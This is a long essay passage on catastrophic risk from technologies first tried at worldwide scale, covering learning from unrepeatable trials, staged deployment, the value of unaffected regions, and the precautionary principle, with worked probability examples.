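# Catastrophic risk from a worldwide trial that leaves no region unaffected

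## What a single worldwide trial is

A worldwide trial is the first use of a technology or an economic system at a scale that exposes the whole world to its failure. Several writers have held that such a trial adds to the danger the same technology would pose in one country. A question that the Canadian author Ronald Wright asked in *A Short History of Progress* (2004) helps explain their reasoning: if individual civilizations so often destroy themselves, why has civilization as a whole done so well? He answered that nature regenerated the land people had worn out, and that people moved to other lands that were still untouched.

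Wright calls the way a society undoes itself a "progress trap", a chain of successes that leads to disaster once it reaches a certain scale. In the old cases the damage stayed local. In *Ronald Wright: Can We Still Dodge the Progress Trap?*, written fifteen years after the book, Wright (2019) shows how much has changed with population figures: perhaps 200 million people on Earth at the height of the Roman Empire, two billion a century ago, and nearly eight billion in 2019. He thinks worldwide civilization is the greatest experiment yet, and he asks whether it may also prove the greatest trap. A column at Common Dreams (2013), which cites Wright and the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, states with much more certainty that this time the whole planet goes down together, with no new lands left to exploit.

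Wright's figures don't support that conclusion. They suggest that vacant land has become scarce, but a failure that begins in one place might still not reach others. Rescue depends on an unaffected region, meaning a populated area that keeps its institutions, skills and production while others fail, and a crowded planet could have plenty of those. There is also some reason to be wary of writing about collapse. According to an essay at the History News Network, authors often present past collapses as cautionary tales, to frighten readers into changing their ways before they bring down a global civilization. Such a tale can be true, but the claim that a collapse would be worldwide needs its own argument.

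### How far the word "experiment" fits

An ordinary experiment has a comparison group, repetition and a limit on the damage it can do. In a drug trial, for example, researchers give the drug to some patients and a dummy pill to others, so that they can see what would have happened without it. They repeat the trial on new patients in case the first result was luck. They also start with few people and stop if those people fall ill, to limit the harm from a mistake.

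The history of civilization had rough equivalents of all three features, though it was never an experiment in this strict sense. There were many societies, they rose and fell at different times, and the fall of one usually left others standing. Wright's publisher describes this history as an experiment that people have taken part in for 10,000 years and seldom controlled. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* proposes to treat past civilizations as population ecologists treat animals, as a cohort whose members live for different lengths of time, which is impossible with only one civilization.

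A worldwide trial has no comparison group, because everyone is in it, and it can't be repeated, because there is only one world. Whether the damage is limited depends on how fast the harm arrives and whether anyone can stop it. A trial is worldwide because of how far its failure reaches, which can differ greatly from how widely people use the thing being tried. People ride bicycles on every continent, but that isn't a worldwide trial because a broken bicycle hurts only one rider. The exhaust from a single coal plant, however, mixes into the atmosphere that everybody shares.

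An early and famous use of the idea concerned the burning of coal and oil. In the mid-1950s most scientists assumed that the oceans would quickly absorb the carbon dioxide that industry emitted. The oceanographer Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess set out to measure how fast the gas passes into the sea. At the end of *Carbon dioxide exchange between atmosphere and ocean*, Revelle and Suess (1957) described the burning of fossil fuels as a "large scale geophysical experiment" that could not have happened in the past and could never be repeated.

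According to Spencer Weart in the American Institute of Physics' *Roger Revelle's Discovery* (2021), Revelle did not mean the sentence as a warning, though it is easy to read it as one. He had used nearly the same words before Congress in early 1956, and "experiment" sounded benign and progressive to him. He saw a chance to study how carbon moves through air and water, and the paper goes on to recommend the coming International Geophysical Year, a period of coordinated research, for gathering the data. In 1966 he still thought that the rise in carbon dioxide called for "more curiosity than apprehension". Harold Shapiro had already used the word in a darker sense in *Experiment in Annihilation* (1954), an essay on hydrogen-bomb testing written under the pseudonym Laurents.

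Revelle's paper also shows what people can learn without a second Earth. Seawater resists changes in its acidity, so when it takes up some carbon dioxide it releases some of the gas again. Revelle calculated that the sea needed to absorb only about a tenth as much as a simple calculation would suggest. As Weart explains in the American Institute of Physics history, the reactions had been in published tables since the 1930s, but nobody had worked out this consequence. Revelle himself worked it out late, and the paragraph is taped into the archived draft on a different kind of paper. Laboratory chemistry was a partial test, a test of one part whose result somebody must extrapolate to the whole, and for some twenty years nobody did. The fact that the trial was unrepeatable did not cause that ignorance or Revelle's next mistake, which was to assume that industry would keep emitting at the rate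 of the 1950s. On that assumption he forecast that carbon dioxide would level off after a few centuries, at most 40 percent higher, though before publication he added a remark that the build-up might become significant if fuel use kept growing exponentially.

The missing comparison group gave climate scientists more lasting trouble. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, says that by traditional standards an unequivocal finding about the cause of warming would take controlled experiments on the climate, and that there is "no spare Earth with which to experiment". Researchers in effect use a simulated Earth without human emissions as the comparison group. They establish that the climate has changed, then check that the change matches what computer models produce when they include human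 emissions and does not match plausible explanations that leave those emissions out. Different causes also leave different patterns across latitude, height and season, even where they would raise the average temperature by the same amount, which helps researchers tell them apart.

The substitute worked, but slowly. The IPCC scientists recount that in 1980 nobody could detect human-caused warming in the records, though researchers predicted at about that time that it would become evident within two decades. By 2021, the IPCC was calling human influence on the warming "unequivocal" (Congressional Research Service, 2021), a word the scientists of 2007 had used in connection with controlled experiments. So people can learn from a trial that they cannot repeat. In this case, they learned while the trial was running and much of the gas was already in the air. They identified the cause of the warming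 with this confidence, but how much harm the warming will do is a separate and harder question.

### Learning and recovery

Revelle was writing about knowledge in that sentence, not about who would help if the experiment went badly. The philosopher Günther Anders took up that worry in *Reflections on the H Bomb* in the spring of 1956. He observed that every earlier threat had been partial, destroying people, cities, empires or cultures while mankind survived. Individuals had always been mortal, but the larger human world went on without them, and the hydrogen bomb put that world at risk as well.

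History mostly supports his remark about earlier threats. In *Theories and Models*, a review of theories of societal collapse, Sabin Roman (2023) notes that a catastrophe can wipe out an entire social system, as happened at Pompeii, but that catastrophes have rarely reached far enough to cause widespread collapse. The Roman Empire, for example, lasted for centuries after Pompeii was destroyed.

One claim about a worldwide trial, the learning claim, is that nobody can repeat it, so people cannot find out by trial and error what goes wrong. The other, the recovery claim, is that a worldwide failure leaves nobody unaffected who could send help or carry on.

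The learning claim and the recovery claim can each hold without the other. The Sumerians, in what is now Iraq, irrigated their fields until the soil turned to salty desert, as Wright recounts. They had only one plain and could not apply the lesson on another, so the learning claim held for them. The recovery claim did not, because other peoples were farming elsewhere and civilization continued. A large asteroid impact is the reverse case. Geologists can learn what impacts do from the craters of earlier ones, and astronomers can look for the next, so nobody needs a trial run. Yet a big enough impact would affect every country on Earth. Roman doubts that even this would cause global collapse, which he thinks depends on how fragile a society has become. But his doubt is about how severe the damage would be, whereas the recovery claim starts from how widespread it would be.

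People easily confuse the two claims because an unaffected region helps with both learning and recovery. Neighbours whose fields are still good provide a comparison for working out what went wrong, and they also have grain to send. If no neighbours are unaffected, both benefits are lost, but the remedies differ. Staged deployment, which means releasing something to a few users or places first with a chance to stop before the next stage, helps with learning but doesn't help the survivors if the last stage fails. They could recover with the help of a refuge, a place where people and skills could survive a global catastrophe, though a refuge doesn't show whether the technology is safe.

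Having many countries doesn't by itself solve either problem. In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when several parts fail together because of a single event or shared component. Similarly, a hundred countries that depend on the same system may be part of a single trial, even if they look like a hundred separate ones.

### Collapse, catastrophe and recovery

Testing the recovery claim requires defining what recovers, and from what. The usual starting point is Tainter's definition of collapse, which Roman gives as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of socio-political complexity. The signs include sharp declines in specialised work, central control, trade and the flow of information. The definition does not require deaths, and Roman counts the end of the Soviet Union as a collapse even though most Soviet citizens lived through it. In a Tanner lecture on pre-industrial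 societies, Jared Diamond defines collapse as a local, drastic fall in population, complexity, or both. The word "local" suits his cases but would exclude a worldwide collapse. A definition that works at either scale is a rapid, lasting loss of a society's political and economic complexity, often with loss of population.

Recovery is the return of population, production or institutions after a loss. One can return without the others, so a region can regain its population within a few generations without ever regaining its government. Anyone who reports that a society "recovered" therefore has to specify which of them returned.

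A global catastrophe is severe harm on a world scale from which humanity might still recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. American law uses "existential" more narrowly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as the potential for human extinction only. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in a RAND assessment prompted by the act, likewise separate extinction from events that would significantly harm or set back civilization across the globe. A 2022 U.S. Senate bill puts both kinds under one heading, with examples including pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies.

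The two definitions of "existential" differ on a world in which some people survive but never rebuild. Under the act, this would be only a global catastrophe, because humanity would not be extinct, while the wider definition would count it as existential because the loss is permanent. A disaster that reached every country and killed half of everyone alive would be an unprecedented global catastrophe, but about four billion people would remain, many of them farmers, nurses and engineers. If they rebuilt, the disaster would not be existential under either definition. The recovery claim does not settle whether they could rebuild, because it concerns help from outside the disaster, and a disaster that reaches everywhere can still leave a great many survivors.

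Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Probability theory can show how much one trial teaches and how valuable an unaffected region is, given assumptions that have to come from elsewhere. Historical collapses mostly happened while other societies were still standing, so they are better evidence about outside help than about its absence. Data from past disasters show how fast recovery actually was, and the record of earlier worldwide technologies shows whether people caught the faults in time. Models of global catastrophe estimate which regions it would spare, and studies of rebuilding examine what survivors could do alone. The dispute over advanced AI bears on how far these findings apply to a technology that may behave differently at full scale than it did in testing.

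## Why a trial that cannot be repeated is hard to learn from

Engineers make machines safe largely by studying the ones that broke. After a failure, the survivors work out the cause, change the design and try again. SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed on its first three launches and reached orbit on the fourth. If the first failure had left nobody to build another rocket, the record would be one failed launch, and nobody would have found out whether the design was hopeless or needed only a few repairs.

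Anyone who knew only that the rocket's first three launches had failed would have bet against the fourth. The engineers could improve on that record because they could investigate each failure and change the rocket before the next flight. People who get only one trial have less data, and they also have no later attempt in which to apply a diagnosis, even a correct one.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that human habits for dealing with danger come from long experience of things like poisonous foods, car accidents, epidemics and Chernobyl, which happened many times and left most people alive. With existential risks, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He thinks people must instead foresee new kinds of threat and pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong.

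This is close to true by definition, because humanity never recovers from an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's statement therefore covers fewer cases than it may seem to. He classes a worldwide recession as endurable, and the survivors of an endurable disaster can study it. People can also learn from errors that stop well short of disaster. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 exposed bad management and mistakes in maintenance, operation and design. Yet *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, reports that the average radiation dose to residents within fifty miles was under 1 percent of what they receive from natural sources in a year. People can still learn a good deal from a worldwide technology that gives small warnings of this kind, so the argument applies fully only to a technology whose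 first serious failure is one humanity cannot recover from.

### How much one success shows

A worldwide trial may of course succeed, and then people want to know how much safer they should feel. Suppose that every trial fails with the same unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the next. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians call the largest p at which such a run would still happen one time in twenty the "95 percent upper bound". Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

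p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

After a single success, somebody using this standard can't rule out even a technology that fails 95 times in 100. That figure is an upper bound, not a best guess. Someone who initially thought every failure rate equally likely would, after one success, put the chance of failure next time at one in three, which is still frighteningly high for anything that could harm the whole world.

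It takes about 300 trials without a catastrophe to learn that the risk is below 1 percent per trial. Years of use can count as trials if each year carries the same independent risk, but then the world has to run that risk for about 300 years to learn that it is below 1 percent a year. These figures leave out what people know about the technology from theory and from tests of its parts, which in practice have to provide most of the reassurance.

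In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the word "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. *Science and Trans-Science* gives the example of the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, then estimated at about one in ten million per reactor per year. To check that figure directly, somebody would have to build perhaps 1,000 reactors and run them for 10,000 years. Even that would be weak evidence, because at the estimated rate one would expect only one accident in that time, with a 37 percent chance of seeing none.

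His other example is a low radiation dose of 150 millirems, roughly the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies then accepted. If the effect is proportional to the dose, this should raise the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Confirming that increase would take about eight billion mice at the 95 percent confidence level and 195 million at the 60 percent level.

*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter printed in the same journal and under the same title as Weinberg's article, objected that he had mixed questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. Nobody will ever run a second Earth as a comparison, but more research could answer many narrower questions about how a technology might fail, as it could for Revelle's question about seawater.

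### What a partial test adds

The usual way to get answers before a worldwide trial is to test something smaller. Weinberg notes that when a device is small, like a jet engine, engineers build a full-scale prototype and work out the difficulties on that. They don't do this for a structure as large as the Aswan Dam. Even if they did, the dam might serve for a hundred years, so it would make little sense to wait for the prototype's weaknesses to appear before starting on the next one. Engineers therefore have to extrapolate, and they usually allow for their ignorance by building structures stronger than the calculations require.

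How much a partial test helps depends on the share of flaws it can detect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 technologies have a fatal flaw and that the test gives no false alarms. If the test detects 80 percent of flaws, 20 flawed technologies pass along with the 900 sound ones, so the chance that a technology which passed is fatal is 20 in 920, or 2.2 percent. If it detects only 20 percent, 80 flawed technologies pass and the chance is 80 in 980, or 8.2 percent, which is only slightly lower than the 10 percent chance before testing.

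(For a single technology the 10 percent describes what people know, since the flaw is either there or it isn't. Bostrom makes this point about the first test of an atomic bomb. Some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which later turned out to be physically impossible, but the decision was still a risky one given what they knew.)

Repeating the weaker test sometimes helps. If it misses flaws at random, ten passes in a row lower the 8.2 percent chance to about 1.2 percent. But if it misses the same flaws every time, because 80 of the 100 appear only at full scale, passes after the first add nothing, and the chance stays at 8.2 percent however carefully people test at the smaller scale.

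A limited trial can miss several kinds of flaw. Some depend on a total quantity, such as the carbon dioxide from all the world's coal plants, and nobody could have detected them by watching one plant. Others are rare. If a combination of faults has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on any day at any one site, it will probably not turn up in a year's trial at a single site, but with 10,000 sites it will turn up about every hundred days. Other flaws lie in the connections between parts. Engineers can calculate how often a single part fails and install a backup, but Short (1990) points out in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* that the chance of failure may rise in unknown ways once parts depend closely on one another. Some harms are also slow to appear. Morone and Woodhouse report that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and that evidence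 on lead and asbestos took longer.

The detection rate is the hardest number to get. Measuring it means comparing test results with the flaws that later appeared at full scale, and before the first full-scale use, none have appeared. Weinberg makes the same complaint about reactor estimates. Engineers draw up a tree of possible accidents and fill in failure rates from component tests, but they have no proof that they have thought of every way the reactor could fail. Someone who thinks a test is equally likely to catch 80 percent of flaws or 20 percent should put the danger after a pass at 5.3 percent.

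### A record without worldwide disasters

Some people take comfort from the fact that humanity has been around for roughly 200,000 years and nothing has ended it yet. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this is less reassuring than it looks, because if a disaster had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to find evidence of it.

Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the effect with a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving. There is no eruption in 50 percent of possible histories, an eruption that people survive in 5 percent, and an eruption that kills everyone in 45 percent. Survivors therefore exist in 55 percent of histories, and only one in eleven of those includes an eruption. The true chance, one in two, is 5.5 times as high as survivors would estimate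 from their history. The gap is bigger for deadlier events, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should place no confidence in estimates based on history for events certain to kill everyone.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, arguing in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that survival is itself evidence about the risk. The calculation starts from a known chance of eruption and works out what survivors would see, whereas real investigators have the record and want to know the chance. Suppose that the chance of a fatal eruption in each period is either 50 percent or 1 percent. People would survive ten periods about one time in a thousand if the chance were 50 percent, and about nine times in ten if it were 1 percent. Anyone who finds that ten periods have passed safely therefore has very good reason to believe the lower figure,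 even though nobody would have been alive to observe a fatal eruption.

When some eruptions are survivable, people's survival suggests that eruptions are rarer than the record shows, while the selection effect suggests that they are more common. Thomas shows that these effects cancel, so the observed frequency over a long record is about right. He supports this by imagining a Martian who studies Earth's volcanoes from safety. The Martian could have discovered a fatal eruption and someone on Earth could not, but both have the same evidence about how often volcanoes erupt, so they should reach the same estimate.

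Thomas expects some philosophers to dispute one of his premises, that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on how many people would exist under each outcome, but his position seems stronger than theirs. His argument is much less reassuring about new technology than about volcanoes, however, and he acknowledges that people have little to go on when a catastrophe would be of a novel kind. The long record contains no trials of machines that had not yet been built, and the record that includes modern technology is short. By the formula above, eighty years without a worldwide disaster put an upper bound of 3.7 percent on the chance of one each year. The true rate may be lower, but eighty years are too few to rule out a rate that high, which would make a disaster within the next hundred years about 98 percent likely.

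### The case for going ahead anyway

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that demanding "trial without error" makes people less safe. Under this demand, nobody may try anything new until they can show it will do no harm. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he holds that learning from error and recovering from it is usually the better strategy. He argues that safety and danger come from the same things, so a regulator who blocks a new drug because of its side effects also blocks its cures, and the people it would have saved never find out. A ban can also introduce new risks. If a government forbids a slightly toxic chemical with a long history of use, manufacturers may switch to a substitute they know much less about, according to a summary of his work by Contemporary Thinkers.

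A good deal of evidence supports Wildavsky. Morone and Woodhouse began their research believing that the United States had regulated risky technologies badly. They looked at nuclear power, toxic chemicals and genetic engineering, all of which had provoked dire warnings, and found that none had caused a catastrophe in the country. They admit that this might be luck, or that some of the harm had yet to appear. But they also found that regulators had limited the possible damage in advance, allowed for the worst where they were unsure, and run tests, rather than simply waiting for errors. The good record therefore supports Wildavsky's optimism rather better than it supports trial and error.

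Wildavsky's argument also depends on parts of a system failing independently, which may not happen in a worldwide trial. He believes that a system as a whole stays safe because its parts take risks and some of them fail, which he calls the rule of sacrifice. As Short notes, Wildavsky adds that backups work only if the failure of one part is independent of the failure of the others. In a common-cause failure, the parts fail together, and none is left to benefit from the sacrifice. Wildavsky and Weiner had made a similar concession ten years earlier in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), where they wrote that people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover if "the slightest error could ramify throughout the system to cause catastrophe".

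That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how to anticipate dangers. Wildavsky preferred prevention only where people can predict a danger well and also know what to do about it, and an untried worldwide technology is among the least likely to meet either condition. People may therefore be unable to rely on either trial and error or foresight. The concession also doesn't help anyone decide which technologies are exceptional, and opponents of almost any technology can claim that it is.

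Declining a technology is also an untested course, and it may leave the world without something it turns out to need. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) tries to quantify this for science as a whole, weighing its benefits to health and income against the danger that it will help someone engineer a deadly virus. If there is no risk of ending civilization, faster science is worth having in his model as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percent to yearly mortality. The forecasts he trusts most are well below that.

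Once extinction is possible, whether to speed up science depends on whose forecast one believes. In a large forecasting tournament, the subject experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts did. The superforecasters were generalists with a good record on short-range questions. If the experts are right, one version of Clancy's model implies that speeding up science is a mistake for anyone who values the long-run future at more than a hundred years of present welfare. One would have to value the future enormously more than that to reach the same conclusion from the superforecasters' figures.

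The usual argument for waiting is that people who wait can still change their minds, while people who go ahead cannot. Often this is true, and then delay lets them learn more at little risk. But the argument is weak when the present course is itself getting more dangerous, or when people are dying of something the technology would cure. It also assumes that somebody uses the delay to find things out, since waiting ten years without testing anything would leave the 10 percent chance of a fatal flaw unchanged.

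A more philosophical objection is that every event in history happens only once, so if people could not learn about unrepeatable trials, they could not make sensible decisions about war, law or most of politics either. Nobody could rerun the Cuban missile crisis, in which, as Weinberg observes, President Kennedy had to estimate how one particular man, Khrushchev, would behave. But learning does not require exact repetition. Every bridge stands on its own ground, and engineers still learn from the ones that collapsed, because bridges resemble each other in the ways that determine whether they collapse. Where the theory is good, people do not even need similar cases. Physicists can work out the path of an object from its position, its speed and the forces on it, even if nobody has thrown it before.

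This objection refutes the claim that whatever happens only once is unknowable. How much people can learn about a worldwide trial beforehand depends on whether they have similar cases or a reliable theory, and they may disagree about how similar the cases are. Someone who regards a new technology as one more in a long series of inventions will find hundreds of reassuring precedents, but none of them will seem relevant to someone who thinks the technology differs in the respect that matters. Counting precedents cannot settle this disagreement, because the two people disagree about which cases to count.

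### Releasing a technology in stages

The most practical objection is that hardly anything has to reach the whole world at once. Staged deployment, which software companies use for many updates, turns what looked like a single trial into a series of trials.

Releasing a product in stages works very well for some harms. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in a thousand, at random and soon after they start using it. Among the first 3,000 users, there is a 95 percent chance of at least one case, and the expected number is three. If the maker had released it to eight billion people on the same day, about eight million would have been harmed. During the first stage, most people don't have the product yet, so they can serve as the comparison group that a worldwide trial lacks.

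A staged rollout limits harm only if the harm appears before the next stage begins, and slow harms may not. A company that starts with 1 percent of the world and doubles its coverage every month will reach everyone in seven months. If the harm took 25 years to detect, as with DDT, and the company waited that long before each doubling, the same seven doublings would take 175 years. No company would wait that long, and it isn't obvious that one should, because people would have to go without a useful product in the meantime.

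The harm also has to stay within the stage where it starts. A small first release gives little protection against something that spreads by itself, such as an engineered microbe, because the first stage may be the only one that anyone controls. A flaw that appears only when more than half the world depends on a technology will not appear in any stage that covers less than half. Smaller steps still help with such a flaw if the damage arrives slowly enough for people to stop and they are willing to give up something they rely on. Apart from any learning, smaller steps also leave some of the world without the technology until the last stage, and those places may be able to send help if it fails.

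## What an unaffected region is worth

A region that escapes a disaster can send the others food, doctors and electricians, and later the money and machinery for rebuilding. It also still has the knowledge that people pass on by working together and never write down. Survivors elsewhere can copy its working institutions, or flee there if things get bad enough.

Food and room for refugees run out much sooner than knowledge does. Suppose the world consists of ten regions of equal size. If one fails, the other nine can supply half its usual food by giving up less than 6 percent of their own. If nine fail, half of the last region's food would meet less than 6 percent of the others' needs. If nine regions share the refugees from the tenth equally, each grows by 11 percent, but a single region that took in everybody would have ten times its original population. Knowledge lasts longer because people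 who teach nine other regions to run a power station can still run their own. One unaffected region might therefore be enough for the world to recover eventually, but keeping most people alive takes several.

Unaffected neighbours don't always help out of kindness. Stephen Davies of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a London think tank, writes in *From Regions to the World* (2024) that spared regions can "recuperate" stricken ones. But he also notes that neighbours have typically kept a collapsing society going by invading it.

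### Ten separate regions and one joined system

Suppose that each of the ten regions has a 10 percent chance of failing in a century, and that a failure in one has no effect on the others. On average, one region fails per century. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. The chance that all ten fail in the same century is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

The figure of one in ten billion is a little too reassuring, because one unaffected region may be too few for a rescue. If a rescue takes at least six unaffected regions, it becomes impossible once five have failed, which happens in about one century in 600.

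Now suppose the regions join into one system, with a single power grid, currency and food supply, and that this system also has a 10 percent chance of failing in a century. The average loss is still one region per century (10 percent of ten), so comparing average losses would show no difference between the two arrangements. But now either all the regions fail or none do, and the chance of losing all ten rises from one in ten billion to one in ten.

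The 10 percent for the joined system is an assumption, and the true figure depends on what the regions use each other for. If any region can stand in for any other, the system fails only when all ten do, and the chance of that is again one in ten billion. If each region makes a part that all the others need, the system fails whenever any one of them does, and the chance of total loss is 65 percent. Real economies contain some of each, since many countries can grow wheat but very few can make the most advanced computer chips.

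### A shock that reaches every region

Even otherwise unconnected regions share an atmosphere, so a big enough volcanic eruption could ruin all of them. Suppose the chance of such a common-cause failure is 1 percent per century, and local risks are slightly lower than before, so that each region still has a 10 percent chance of failing overall. The chance of losing all ten is now about 1 percent, roughly a hundred million times the figure for independent regions. Nobody could detect the change by studying one region, because each is exactly as likely to fail as before.

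A shared shock also limits how much safety more regions can add. The chance of total loss would be 1.8 percent with two regions, 1.07 percent with three, and 1.00 percent with ten. After the third region, people would do better to work on the shock itself, or to prepare one region to withstand it.

The 1 percent is only an illustration, and real figures are hard to find. Davies puts the chance of a natural pandemic as bad as the Black Death at about 0.3 percent a year, or 26 percent a century. But the Black Death killed about 40 percent of Europeans in four years without ending European civilization, so the 26 percent is not the chance of losing every region.

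Shared causes of failure can be hard to notice until something breaks. Car manufacturers thought they had reduced the risk to their supply of parts, but all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which shut down after the 2011 tsunami in Japan. Manheim describes this case in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* and cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, where 12 to 13 percent of direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further back. Parts can also fail together without a common supplier. The security flaw called Spectre affected computer processors across the industry because their designers all used the same general technique for guessing which instructions would come next.

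### When joining makes failure less likely

Regions still have good reason to join together. When one region's harvest fails, the others can make up the shortfall before anyone starves, and a bigger market can support more specialists and researchers. Davies accepts that today's connected world is less likely to collapse than the isolated civilizations of the past, because it is richer and more inventive, but he expects that a collapse would be far worse.

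Suppose joining the regions lowers the system's chance of failure from 10 percent a century to 5 percent. The average loss is then half a region per century, compared with one region if they stay separate. But the chance of at least one total failure within ten centuries is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

| Arrangement | Average regions lost per century | Chance of losing all ten in a century | Chance of this within ten centuries |
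|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate regions | 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a billion |
| Ten regions with a 1% shared shock | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| One system with a 10% risk | 1 | 10% | 65% |
| One system with a 5% risk | 0.5 | 5% | 40% |

For the separate regions, the last column assumes that neighbours rebuild any failed region before the next century starts. Without rebuilding, the chance that all ten regions had failed by the end of ten centuries would be 1.4 percent instead of one in a billion, and after fifty centuries it would be 95 percent. Separate regions are safe over the long run mainly because the surviving ones rebuild the others.

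The joined system has no neighbours, so survivors would have to rebuild without outside help. If they always succeeded, the 40 percent would be the chance of at least one terrible century, and joining would still do less damage than staying separate, with an average of five regional failures instead of ten over ten centuries. The chance of a permanent loss within ten centuries would be 22 percent if they succeeded half the time and 5 percent if they succeeded nine times in ten. Whether integration is worth the danger therefore depends on how likely people would be to rebuild by themselves.

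Comparing the joined system only with perfectly independent regions is also unfair, because eruptions and asteroids have always been able to affect every region at once. The realistic alternative is the second row of the table, where the chance of total loss is 1 percent. If a joined world became rich and organised enough to deflect asteroids and stop pandemics, and this brought its chance of total loss below 1 percent, joining would be better by every measure in the table.

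### Local harm and ruin

In the example, losing all ten regions at once counts as ten times as bad as losing one. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reject this way of counting. They hold that destroying everything is much worse than ten times the destruction of a tenth, because a system that has lost a tenth can recover. When harm stays local, they accept weighing it against the benefits in the usual way. But if an action might cause harm that spreads and ends in irreversible ruin, they think whoever proposes it should have to show that it is almost certainly safe before anyone takes it.

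One of their reasons is that small risks add up when people keep taking them. A one in ten thousand chance of ruin may look acceptable once, and people who survive it will find the next such risk just as acceptable. After 10,000 of these risks, the cumulative chance of ruin is 63 percent, and after 30,000 it is 95 percent.

Taleb and colleagues' other main reason is that places are connected. Independent shocks tend to average out, so no single one matters much. When places depend on each other, one shock can set off the next until a single event accounts for most of the damage ever done. Statisticians call this distribution of damage fat-tailed. Taleb and colleagues think that oceans, deserts and mountains used to keep most natural shocks local, and that modern transport and trade have weakened these barriers. They give the 2008 financial crash as an example of how past data can mislead,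 because the data had been so stable since the 1980s that economists named the period "the great moderation".

Taleb and colleagues treat small amounts of nuclear power as a local risk and genetically modified crops as a risk of ruin, because modified plants can breed with wild ones and nobody can recall them. This seems hasty, because a plant's ability to spread everywhere shows that its harm could be worldwide, not that it would be ruinous. A crop that spread to every continent and reduced harvests by 1 percent would do worldwide harm without causing ruin.

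Taleb and colleagues object to the usual practice of asking biologists how bad the harm might be. They call it the carpenter fallacy, because people who know how to build a roulette wheel are not thereby experts on the risks of gambling. The statistician Gelman (2015) liked the comparison and agreed that risks which strike everyone together need different treatment from car crashes, though he was sceptical of arguments about the burden of proof. A reader of his blog replied that if you want to know whether a roulette wheel is fair, it helps to know how it was built. I think most statisticians would agree that the reader is right, and the ten regions illustrate why. We can calculate how a 1 percent chance of a shared shock changes the chance of total loss, but only people who study volcanoes or crops can say whether the chance of that shock should be 1 percent or one in a billion.

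The rule has a more serious problem when nobody knows the probabilities. Taleb and colleagues treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so any chance of it above zero outweighs every possible benefit. In the example, ten regions with a shared shock have a 1 percent chance of total loss and the joined system has a 10 percent chance. Multiplying either chance by an infinite harm gives an infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the safer arrangement. Banning a crop can also carry a risk of ruin, if the crop would have prevented a worldwide famine, and then banning it and allowing it both have an infinite expected loss.

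Taleb and colleagues avoid complete paralysis by treating some risks as practically zero, such as the ordinary variations that life on Earth has survived for three billion years. Several of Gelman's readers complained that Taleb and colleagues never say how small a risk must be to count as practically zero. A new technology has no such record of survival, so people who disagree about whether its risk is "genuine" can apply the same rule and reach opposite conclusions.

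This is partly a problem for everyone. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, and *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes it as an unresolved difficulty for decision theory and regulators. But the precautionary principle also has its own difficulty. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle, which show how hard it is to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Most people accept such trade-offs. For example, any international flight might carry a new virus, but hardly anyone would ban all international flights for that reason.

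One solution is to treat ruin as an enormous but finite loss. A 1 percent chance of ruin is then better than a 10 percent chance, as it should be, but people must again weigh harms against benefits, which requires the numbers they lacked. The proposal's more useful advice is to ask early whether a harm could spread, because people can sometimes answer that even when they can't estimate how likely the harm is.

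### Whether the world is becoming more fragile

Manheim thinks ordinary, useful inventions could cause a collapse even if no single one is dangerous. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, the world will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

He starts with farms. A family farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and if an animal died, the farmer could often borrow one from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and remote servers, and when a server fails, it fails for the neighbours as well. If a system needs all of its parts, and the parts fail independently with probabilities F₁, F₂ and so on, the chance that the system fails is

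1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

With 100 parts that each have a 0.1 percent chance of failing in a year, this comes to 9.5 percent.

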